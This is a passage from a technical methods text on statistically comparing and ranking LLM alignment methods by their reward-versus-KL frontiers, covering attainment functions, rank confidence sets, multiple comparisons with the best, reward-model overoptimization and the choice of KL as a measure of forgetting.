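Researchers in multi-objective optimisation have a similar problem, because each run of a randomised algorithm gives a different set of trade-offs. *On the Performance Assessment and Comparison of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimizers* (Fonseca and Fleming, 1996) proposed describing typical performance by something like a median. *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function* (Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall, 2001) formalised the idea using the *attainment function*, which is the probability that one run finds at least one solution meeting a given goal.

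For alignment, a goal would be a KL of at most K and a reward gain of at least R. A whole sweep, with one model trained at each setting, would correspond to one optimisation run. If 12 of 20 sweeps contain a model with a reward gain of at least 1.5 and a KL of at most 5 nats, the estimated attainment function for that goal is 0.6. The curve where the function equals 0.5 is a median frontier. At a fixed KL budget, the function gives the distribution of the best reward in a sweep, so comparing two methods at that budget means checking whether one distribution stochastically dominates the other.

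Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete (2005), in *Exploring the Performance of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimisers with the Second-Order Attainment Function*, compared two genetic algorithms on a controller-design problem, with 21 runs of each. One looked better on the plot, and the largest difference in their shares of successful runs at any goal was 0.571, or 12 runs out of 21. A permutation test on that difference still gave a p-value of 0.091. A difference that large would have been highly significant at a single goal chosen in advance, but the test had to allow for a search over every goal.

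They then tested pairs of goals, comparing how often each method met both in the same sweep, and found a significant difference (p = 0.016). A frontier through averages doesn't show this. Two methods may each reach a low-KL goal in half their sweeps and a high-KL goal in half, but one may always reach the two goals together while the other never reaches both in the same sweep.

Attainment functions only partly suit alignment. The null hypothesis in these tests is again equality. A sweep's attainment also depends on which KLs its models happen to reach, so two methods with the same frontier can have different attainment functions if one has models at 2, 4 and 8 nats and the other at 3, 5 and 9. Even with only three settings per sweep, matching the 21 runs per algorithm would require training 63 models per method. The test is most useful when it is feasible to run many sweeps and both methods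 can target the same KLs. *Attainment Function Tools* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and colleagues, 2011) provides software for the test, but the software assumes equal numbers of runs.

### Error in KL

So far we have treated K as exact. Errors in K matter most where the frontier is steep. Suppose each model's KL also varies between seeds, independently of its reward, with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. At 3 nats, where A's frontier rises by 0.30 per nat and B's by 0.33, this variation raises the standard error of the gap from 0.093 to 0.172 and lowers z from 3.3 to 1.8. At 9 nats, where both curves are nearly flat, the standard error grows only from 0.141 to 0.145.

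A's only clear advantage is therefore in the region most sensitive to KL error. The advantage is still significant in a test at 3 nats alone, but it no longer exceeds the band's threshold of 2.2. KL error weakens the result less if runs with higher KL also tend to have higher reward.

Variation in K can also bias the comparison. Suppose a method's frontier is √(2K), and two runs of one setting land on it at 2 and 6 nats. Their rewards are 2.00 and 3.46, so their average point is at 4 nats with a reward of 2.73, below the frontier's 2.83. Averaging therefore makes a method look worse when its KL varies more between seeds, even if every run is on the frontier. If each seed has a full sweep, we can avoid most of this bias by interpolating each sweep's reward at fixed KLs and then averaging.

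### When the curves cross

If the frontiers cross within the range, it is useful to report where each method is better. In the earlier variant of the example, where B's 9-nat model has a reward of 2.4 and K is again exact, the estimated frontiers cross at about 5.6 nats.

Either method might now be ahead, so we need a two-sided band, with c ≈ 2.5. It shows A ahead from 3 to about 3.8 nats and B ahead from about 8.7 to 9 nats. Between 3.8 and 8.7 nats, the data don't determine the order. That interval is also a 95% confidence range for the crossing point, so reporting only that "the curves cross at 5.6 nats" would be far too precise.

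Researchers should report all three regions and plot D(K) with its band. A single average gap over the range could be close to zero even if each method had a large advantage somewhere. A developer who already has a KL budget can use an ordinary test of D(K) only at that budget, which takes far fewer runs when the gap there is large.

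## How should several methods be ranked?

A practical way to rank several methods is to subtract a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence from each method's reward and compare the average scores, J(β) = R − βK. A typical experiment won't be enough to rank all the methods this way, but it can usually narrow down which of them might be best.

Dominance alone can't produce a full ranking. If two frontiers cross, neither method dominates the other, even when we know both curves exactly. Five methods make ten pairs that might cross. A full ranking therefore needs a criterion that turns each curve into one number.

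### Four criteria and their winners

The choice of criterion can decide the winner. In the variant of the two-method example where the frontiers cross at 5.6 nats, A's models are at (2, 1.0), (4, 1.6) and (8, 2.0), and B's are at (3, 0.9), (5, 1.65) and (9, 2.4). With exact measurements and mixtures allowed, the results are:

| Criterion | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward at 5 nats | 1.70 | 1.65 | A |
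| Reward at 9 nats | 2.00 | 2.40 | B |
| Average height from 3 to 8 nats | 1.73 | 1.69 | A |
| Average height from 3 to 9 nats | 1.78 | 1.79 | B |
| Mean gap to the pooled frontier (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.17 | A |
| Best J at β = 0.1 | 1.20 | 1.50 | B |
| Best J at β = 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | A |

Comparing reward at a fixed KL budget suits a developer who has such a budget. Rescaling the KL axis doesn't change the result, but ruling out mixtures does, because B would then lead at 5 nats, by 1.65 to 1.60. Only the models next to the budget determine the result, so most of the runs in a sweep don't reduce its noise. Errors in KL also affect the result, in proportion to the frontier's slope at the budget.

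The area between two curves, divided by the width of the range, is the difference in their average heights. This measure favours methods that do well over a wide range, and it is often less noisy because more models contribute. But the range and the scale of the axis implicitly determine how much each KL value counts. Moving the right-hand end of the range from 8 to 9 nats changes the winner in the table, and averaging over the logarithm of KL from 3 to 9 nats would change it back to A.

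The mean inefficiency score favours a method whose settings are all close to the frontier, so it depends on which settings the researcher tried. If we dropped B's poor 3-nat model, B's mean gap would fall from 0.17 to 0.06 and B would rank first, even though nobody would deploy that model. Noise affects the ranking twice, because a lucky run improves its own method's score and raises the frontier used to score the others.

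Economists have a formal test for this criterion. Simar and Wilson compare the mean efficiencies of two groups after correcting each for bias with the split-sample jackknife. For vertical gaps, the statistic is

z = [(ḡ_B − b_B) − (ḡ_A − b_A)] / √(s_A²/n_A + s_B²/n_B),

where ḡ is a method's mean gap, b its estimated bias, s the standard deviation of its gaps and n its number of runs. Suppose each method has 40 runs and s = 0.2, the mean gaps are 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B, and the biases are −0.03 and −0.05. Then z is 2.7, compared with 2.2 without the correction.

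The test's default version hides any difference between the two methods' frontiers, but Simar and Wilson mention a version for a common frontier, which is more useful for ranking. Even so, the test is a poor fit for most alignment sweeps because it requires independent samples, which shared prompts rule out, and assumes that every measured point is attainable.

### Putting a price on divergence

A method's score is the J(β) of its best model, where J(β) is the usual alignment objective, measured from the reference model. In the original example, where B's last model has a reward of 1.9, A scores 1.20 and B scores 1.15 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.3, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.15.

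The main convenience is that each run gives a single number, so ordinary averages and standard errors apply without interpolating between models at different KLs. If the researcher measures reward and KL on the same responses, their errors also largely cancel for a model close to the optimum for that β. A method whose KL varies a lot between seeds may score lower on average, but that is a real loss to someone whose objective subtracts β for every nat of KL.

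Nothing about the concave frontier is lost if we calculate J for every β. Let J*(β) be a method's highest score among its settings. Its frontier, with mixtures allowed, is

F(K) = min over β ≥ 0 of [J*(β) + βK].

Each β gives a straight line that none of the method's models lies above, and the frontier at each KL is the height of the lowest line. At 5 nats, A's line for β = 0.1 is at 1.20 + 0.5 = 1.70, and its line for β = 0.3 is at 0.40 + 1.5 = 1.90. The β = 0.1 line is the lowest at that KL, so A's frontier there is 1.70.

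J corresponds to profit in economics. In *Profit, Directional Distance Functions, And Nerlovian Efficiency*, Chambers, Chung and Fare revived Nerlove's 1965 proposal to measure efficiency as the difference between maximum and actual profit. They proved that, for a convex technology, a firm's distance from the frontier equals its smallest profit shortfall over all prices, suitably scaled. For example, B's 3-nat model falls short of A's best score by 0.60 at β = 0.1, 0.40 at β = 0.3 and 0.60 at β = 0.5. The smallest shortfall, 0.40, equals the model's DEA gap.

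Simar and Wilson (2019), in *Technical, Allocative and Overall Efficiency*, conclude that the error in estimated profit efficiency shrinks as 1/n, much faster than the error in a DEA score. This rate favors J only if many firms have profits right up to the maximum. If the frontier curves, few points lie close to its tangent of slope β, and the rough argument used earlier for DEA gives n^(−2/3) for profit too. With repeated runs at fixed settings, the better argument for J is that its average is an ordinary mean, so noise doesn't bias it.

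The maximum over settings is still biased. At β = 0.1, A's 4-nat and 8-nat models tie at 1.20. With one run per setting and a standard deviation of 0.1, A's highest measured score would average 1.26 and B's would average 1.16. A's expected lead would be 0.10, twice its true lead of 0.05. Choosing each method's setting on one set of seeds and scoring it on another removes this bias.

J is the wrong criterion for a strict KL budget, because a method can exceed the budget and still score well if its reward is high enough to offset the KL penalty. β depends on the scale of the reward, so it is easier to interpret in standard deviations of the reference model's reward per nat.

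A developer who can't justify a single β can use a range. In the crossing variant, B wins when β is below 0.16 and A wins when it is between 0.16 and 0.5. If β could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, either method could rank first, and more training runs wouldn't settle which. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues, 2026) faces the same problem in ranking American birth cohorts and regions by a measure of welfare that depends on how much one dislikes unequal opportunity. It therefore reports bounds on each rank over a plausible range of that parameter. Unambiguous rankings were rare, even over a small part of the range.

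### Which methods could be best?

Suppose we compare five methods at β = 0.1. We have already chosen a setting for each method and trained five new seeds at that setting. The standard deviation of J between runs is 0.1 for every method, so the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of 0.063.

| Method | Mean J | Could it be best? | Shortfall from the best | Possible ranks |
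|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | Yes | 0–0.10 | 1–3 |
| B | 1.15 | Yes | 0–0.20 | 1–3 |
| C | 1.08 | Yes | 0–0.27 | 1–4 |
| D | 0.95 | No | 0–0.40 | 3–4 |
| E | 0.70 | No | 0.23–0.65 | 5 |

The third and fourth columns come from *multiple comparisons with the best*, which Horrace and Schmidt (2000), in *Multiple Comparisons with the Best, with Economic Applications*, introduced to economists. The calculation has three steps:

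1. Multiply the standard error of a difference by a critical value to get a margin h. At the 95% level the critical value is 1.96 for two methods, 2.44 for five and 2.81 for fifteen. Here h is 2.44 × 0.063, or 0.154.
2. Keep every method whose average is within h of the highest average. These are the possible winners.
3. Bound each method's shortfall from the true best. The lower bound is the lowest average among the possible winners, minus the method's own average, minus h. The upper bound is the highest average among the other methods, minus its own average, plus h. Replace negative bounds with zero.

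The procedure works because, whichever of the five methods is truly best, there is a 95% chance that its measured differences from the other four are all within h of the true differences. When they are, the best method's measured result is at most h below any other's, so it stays on the list.

A has the highest average, but the experiment only narrows the choice of best method to A, B and C. D isn't a possible winner, but its shortfall could still be almost zero, because C might be the best method and D is only 0.13 below C, which is less than h.

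If we estimated the standard deviation of 0.1 from these 25 runs, the critical value would rise to about 2.65, but A, B and C would still be the only possible winners. The list may also be longer than necessary. Horrace and Schmidt report simulations in which statements made at the 90% level were often true more than 99% of the time. Having A, B and C on the list is therefore no evidence that they are equally good. If the true difference between A and B is 0.05, we would need about 86 runs of each for an 80% chance of separating them.

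Comparing methods only with a baseline chosen in advance is an easier problem, called comparison with a control. For example, Li's 19 corrected tests compare each variant with plain DPO but don't compare the variants with each other, so they don't show which of the 20 methods is best.

### Confidence sets for ranks

The last column of the table uses all ten pairs. If the five methods were identical and we tested every pair at the 5% level, we would wrongly declare at least one difference 29% of the time. A Bonferroni correction would require a difference of at least 2.81 standard errors. *Holm's procedure* is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It tests the smallest p-value at 0.05/10, the next at 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

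Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, use counts of such comparisons to find the range of ranks a method could have. If *a* methods are significantly better than a given method and *b* are significantly worse, its rank among five methods is between *a* + 1 and 5 − *b*. In the example, the threshold that covers all ten pairs at once is 2.73 standard errors, or 0.17. A and B are significantly better than D, and only E is significantly worse, so D ranks third or fourth.

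Unequal precision can make these sets look strange. Mogstad and colleagues ranked five American commuting zones by a measure of income mobility:

| Zone | Estimate | Standard error | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 2–4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 2–5 |
| Albany | 0.331 | 0.002 | 4–5 |

Albany's estimate is very precise and well below the others, but Albany might still rank fourth because Jordan's estimate is so imprecise. An alignment method with few runs or erratic training would widen its competitors' rank sets in the same way.

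*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) describes free software for computing these sets. The software uses the full covariance matrix of the estimates, so it can account for shared prompts. The squared standard error of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance. Suppose evaluation adds an error of 0.04 to each method's average J in the example, and these errors have a correlation of 0.8 between methods. The standard error of each difference is 0.085 if the correlation is ignored and 0.068 if it is included.

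The software finds the threshold by simulation, much as it does for the simultaneous band, but takes the largest standardised difference over all pairs of methods instead of over KL values.

Bootstrapping the ranks directly, by resampling the data, ranking the methods each time and reporting the middle 95% of ranks, is unreliable when methods are tied. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026), bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks of tied models only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from paired tests with Holm's correction. Bootstrapping the average scores to estimate their covariance matrix is fine if there are enough runs.

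Rank sets can also answer narrower questions, such as which methods belong in the top group. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) sorts models into certified members of that group, certified non-members and unresolved cases. In the example, A and B are certified members of the top three at the 95% level, E is a certified non-member, and C and D are unresolved. These categories are much easier to use than a table of p-values.

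### What counts as one observation?

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, another 2026 paper by Neuhof and Benjamini, shows how much rank sets depend on this choice. They ranked 15 language models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The models were clearly separated when all 570,000 combinations of question and wording counted as individual observations. When the 57 subjects were the observations instead, the rank sets overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses, but only the second allowed for how results would vary with new subjects.

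For alignment methods, the observations have to include training runs, as Mendi and Bent's three conflicting runs showed. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) and *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) construct rank sets for finished language models, but applying the same calculation to the methods that produced those models would greatly understate the uncertainty.

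With enough data, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest an *indifference margin*, under which one model counts as better only if its lead exceeds a stated amount, such as 2 points of accuracy. With a margin of 0.1 in the five-method example, the tests would separate E from A, B and C, but no other pairs.

### From design to report

A researcher who wants to rank several methods could proceed as follows:

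1. **Fix the question before training.** Write down the reward model, the criterion, the range of KL or β, the population of prompts and the smallest difference that matters. J(β) is a good default, but a strict KL budget calls for reward at that budget.
2. **Give every method the same tuning budget.** State it in runs or in compute. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* found its method similar to PPO while using default hyperparameters that earlier work had optimised for PPO. The comparison may therefore have understated the new method.
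3. **Spread the first runs over many settings.** Ten settings with three seeds each give a usable pilot estimate of the variation between runs. Check that each method's models cover the KL range.
4. **Choose the settings.** For each method and each β in the comparison, pick the setting with the highest average J. Don't use these runs again to estimate its score.
5. **Retrain with new seeds.** Use the pilot estimate to decide how many runs the smallest important difference requires. Make sure the seed really changes the order of the training data.
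6. **Evaluate every model on the same new prompts.** Include the reference model, and measure reward and log-ratios on the same responses. Use the same sampling temperature throughout.
7. **Calculate J for each run and average by method.** Estimate a covariance matrix that includes both the variation between seeds and the shared prompts. If the report covers several values of β, simulate one threshold for all pairs and all those values together.
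8. **Report the possible winners first.** Then give the rank sets and the bounds on each method's shortfall. Leave unresolved pairs unresolved, even if the averages suggest an order.
9. **Publish every run, including failures.** Give its K and R, their covariance and the averages for each prompt, so that readers can apply another β or criterion.

The last step would prevent a practice described in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025). In one set of experiments, runs with identical hyperparameters converged at very different rates, so the researchers ran each method three times and reported only the run that converged fastest. Although every method had the same number of attempts, this procedure favours erratic methods and hides the variation that a reader needs to judge the ranking.

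For five methods, the pilot in step 3 takes 150 runs, and five new seeds per method add 25 for a single β. If each run took 20 minutes, as Li's DPO runs on a small model did, training would take about 58 processor-hours and cost about $175. Larger models and methods that sample responses during training would cost more. With a limited budget, it is better to compare fewer methods than to train each one only once.

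## Which errors remain however many runs are averaged?

Averaging more runs doesn't correct the errors that arise if the reward model favours the wrong responses, if KL divergence doesn't measure the harm a developer cares about, or if a ranking holds only for the model and task tested. These errors affect every run in the same way, so averaging narrows the error bars without removing them.

### True reward rises, then falls

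Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how misleading a proxy reward can be. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller proxy models on the labels and optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy.

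As KL grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. With d = √K, these formulas fitted the gold gain:

- **Best-of-N:** R = d(a − b·d)
- **PPO:** R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it then predicted their results up to about 10 nats. If the formulas still hold at higher KL, the gain from best-of-N falls back to zero at four times the KL where it peaks, and the gain from PPO does so at about seven times.

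Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given KL but not the gold reward, though they warn that this finding may be sensitive to hyperparameters. A comparison scored by the proxy would rank PPO with the penalty above PPO without it, and extra seeds would make this false result more statistically significant.

DPO and related methods behave similarly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward, and the PPO formula fit these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

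More preference data delays the peak, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proves that, in a simplified model with normal rewards, M comparisons can support a true gain of at most

σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the chance that any given response is a candidate answer to a new prompt. Ten times as much data therefore adds about 2.3 nats to the useful KL budget. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest gold reward grew roughly as √(log M), although for the smallest proxy log M fitted about as well. The theory explains why true reward stops rising but not why it falls. If the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, more optimisation never lowers the expected true reward. Since nobody knows p for a real dataset, researchers have to find the peak by measuring it.

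### How a rare error takes over

Monteiro Paes and colleagues give an exact formula for the true reward lost by optimising a proxy. Write r* for the gold reward and η for the proxy's error, so that the proxy is r* + η. At a given β, the loss is

Cov(r*, w*·[1 − exp(η/β)/E*[exp(η/β)]]).

Here w* is each response's probability under the optimal policy for the gold reward, divided by its probability under the reference model. E* is an average under that optimal policy, and the covariance is under the reference model. The important term is exp(η/β), because it multiplies the probability of any response that the proxy overrates.

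Suppose the reference model gives good responses (true reward 1) half the time and bad ones (true reward 0) otherwise. The proxy is right about all of them except for one bad response in every 1,000 responses, which it scores at 3. The optimal policies for this proxy are:

| β | K (nats) | Good responses | Overrated responses | Proxy gain | True gain | True gain with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
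| 1 | 0.13 | 72% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 80% | 9% | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 3.71 | 38% | 60% | 1.69 | −0.12 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 6.66 | 2% | 98% | 2.45 | −0.48 | 0.49 |

The loss is less than 0.01 at β = 1 but 0.58 at β = 0.3. An evaluation of the reference model on a few hundred responses could easily miss the error.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially with the error and with 1/β. That fits the middle of this example but isn't true in general, because the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward and some errors do much less damage. If r* and η are independent and normal with standard deviations σ and τ, the loss at a fixed β is exactly zero, so comparing models at equal β would hide this kind of error completely. The proxy's optimum has the same true reward as the gold optimum, but a higher KL. At equal KL, its gain in true reward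 is σ/√(σ² + τ²) of the best possible, or 71% when σ = τ, and this gain never falls as KL grows.

### Scoring with a second reward model

Trained methods usually fall well short of the theoretical limit, so two methods at the same KL can exploit different errors in the reward model.

Suppose method A raises reward by 1.60 and method B raises it by 1.50 at the same KL, but A's responses are 50 tokens longer. If the reward model adds 0.004 per token regardless of quality, length adds 0.20 more to A's score than to B's. A second reward model without this bias would put B ahead by 0.10, but averaging more runs scored by the first model would not reveal the error.

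Correcting for length during training can also change a comparison without preventing overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the frontier of win rate against KL, but the win rate still fell at high KL, perhaps more than without it.

Published rankings change with the judge. In the summarization results of Spangher and colleagues, GRPO was 1 point behind IPO with a 2-billion-parameter judge but 6 points ahead with a 7-billion-parameter one. DPO was 2 points behind Best-of-N cloning with the smaller judge and 1 point ahead with the larger. With 200 prompts, these changes could be noise, so they are only weak evidence of a systematic difference between the judges.

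To measure how much the reward model matters, researchers can retrain it on new samples of preference data, with new seeds. Suppose they train H reward models and do n runs of each method against each one. If a separate evaluator scores all the finished policies, the estimated difference between two methods has a variance of

V/H + 2T/(Hn),

where V is the variance of the true difference across reward models and T is the variance between runs. If both standard deviations are 0.1, 20 runs of each method give these standard errors:

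| Reward models | Runs of each method per reward model | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.039 |

Spreading the runs over several reward models is clearly better, unless training a reward model takes a very large amount of compute. Estimating V and T separately requires at least two runs per reward model. For DPO, the equivalent is to retrain the policy on the same new samples of preference data.

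This design can't remove a bias that all the reward models share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a policy optimised for the average of n independently trained reward models approaches the optimal policy for their *expected* reward, with an error that shrinks as 1/√n. If that expected reward is wrong, the final policy will be wrong too. They note that reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may well share errors. Using an evaluator with a different base model and different data helps, but having people check a sample of the results is a more direct test.

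### What does KL stand for?

The best argument for putting KL on the horizontal axis is that it predicts how much a model forgets. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained models on a new task and measured how much their older abilities declined. The earlier figure of 96% of the variation explained is for a small image classifier. For language models with 3 billion parameters, a quadratic in KL explained 71%.

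In a more direct test in the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would require the least KL divergence and trained a model on them with ordinary supervised learning. It forgot even less than a model trained with reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends on the final model rather than the algorithm used to train it.

They measured KL in the reverse direction, but in the image experiment K itself explained 93% of the variation, so the direction made little difference there. It can matter much more. Compare two policies:

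| Change from the reference model | K (nats) | Reversed KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts a common type of response from 50% to 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Raises a rare type of response from 0.5% to 30% | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The policy that has almost stopped producing half of its old responses has moved less as measured by K. Reversed KL gives the opposite order, which seems closer to what "forgetting" means.

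*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also used reversed KL but found a weaker relationship. Across models, methods and tasks, KL had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting, which accounts for only 27% of the variation. After supervised training on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 14.0 points on other tasks at a KL of 3.0. After GRPO training on an arithmetic game instead, it lost 0.9 points at a KL of 34.9. Within each task, however, GRPO had both the lowest KL and the least forgetting.

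*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that per-token KL had a moderate positive correlation with forgetting on one dataset but often a negative one on another. Each correlation came from only six models and would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so these results are weak evidence either way.

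Forgetting is also only one possible harm. Gao and colleagues argue that KL shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods have optimised, because a policy can move far in ways that don't affect reward, or change its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. For example, always opening with a phrase that the reference model uses 5% of the time adds about 3 nats and may be harmless. A policy that behaves completely differently on one prompt in 1,000 could be dangerous, but a KL of 20 nats on that prompt adds only 0.02 nats to the average.

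The choice of axis can greatly affect how methods compare. In one study, PPO used far more KL than best-of-N for the same gain. Plotting gold reward against proxy reward instead made the two methods look much more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak.

KL is therefore a reasonable proxy for the harm fine-tuning does when comparing similar methods on one task, especially if forgetting is the main concern. If a developer cares about a particular harm, such as lost coding ability or unsafe answers, it is better to measure that harm directly and plot it alongside KL.

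### When does context move the frontier?

A ranking may also depend on the model size, the task or the dataset. Li found that SimPO went from last place to first in a larger model. Economists call such conditions *environmental variables*, such as a farm's rainfall, which is neither an input the farmer chooses nor an output.

Simar and Wilson write Ψ^z for the set of results attainable under conditions z. The *conditional frontier* is the upper edge of Ψ^z, and a firm's conditional score is its distance from that edge. Conditions can move the frontier, change how far firms typically fall below it, or both.

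Pooling firms from different conditions under one frontier is legitimate only if

Ψ^z = Ψ for every z.

This is the *separability condition*, which allows rainfall to affect how close farms get to the frontier, but not the frontier itself. If it fails, a pooled score compares some farms with results nobody could achieve in their climate. Simar and Wilson say that researchers often reject separability when they test it against data.

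Separability generally fails for alignment, and no test is needed to show this, because the reference model, reward model and prompts determine the limit for all policies. In the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the highest estimated gain was about seven times larger on the safety task than on summarization. On a frontier pooled across both tasks, GRPO's best summarization run would therefore score about 10% instead of 73%.

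Dividing rewards by their standard deviation under the reference model helps. If rewards were normal, with the same spread for every prompt, the limit would become √(2K) on every task and would satisfy separability. Real rewards can have ties or long tails, so whether the limit is close to √(2K) should be checked on each task. Even with the same limit on every task, a method's own frontier may still differ between tasks.

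Model size matters too. When Gao and colleagues replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL but rose less, because the larger model started from a higher reward.

With a few distinct tasks, the remedy is to draw a separate frontier for each. For a continuous variable such as model size, the conditional estimators use only runs with similar values. According to Simar and Wilson, this reduces the number of useful points from n to the order of n^(4/(4+d)), where d is the number of such variables. For 100 runs, that is about 40 with one variable and 22 with two.

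### Averaging ranks across tasks

Ranking the methods within each task and then averaging the ranks avoids a pooled frontier, but the average can still mislead if the order of the methods changes between tasks. With Spangher and colleagues' larger judge, IPO beat PPO by 11 points on summarization and lost by 8 on dialogue. This 19-point swing is about 2.8 standard errors if we count only evaluation noise, though we picked this pair after seeing the results. IPO has the higher average win rate, but PPO is probably the better choice for a developer building a chatbot.

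Separability wouldn't solve this, because even if every task had the same frontier, one method could fall further below it on dialogue and another on summarization. An average rank is a good summary only if the differences between methods are similar across tasks, or if the mix of tasks matches how people will use the model.

Average ranks also depend on which other methods are compared. Suppose four methods rank A, B, C, D on two tasks and B, C, D, A on a third. B's average rank is 1.67 and A's is 2.00, so B comes first. If we drop C and D, A's average becomes 1.33 and B's stays at 1.67, so A comes first. Averaging the standardised difference between A and B avoids this problem.

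For a claim about tasks in general, each task counts as one observation, however many runs it has. Suppose method A leads method B by 0.3 standard deviations of reward on one task and by 0.1 on another, both measured perfectly. The average lead is 0.2, but its 95% interval is about −1.1 to 1.5, because two tasks are too few to estimate reliably how much the lead varies across tasks.
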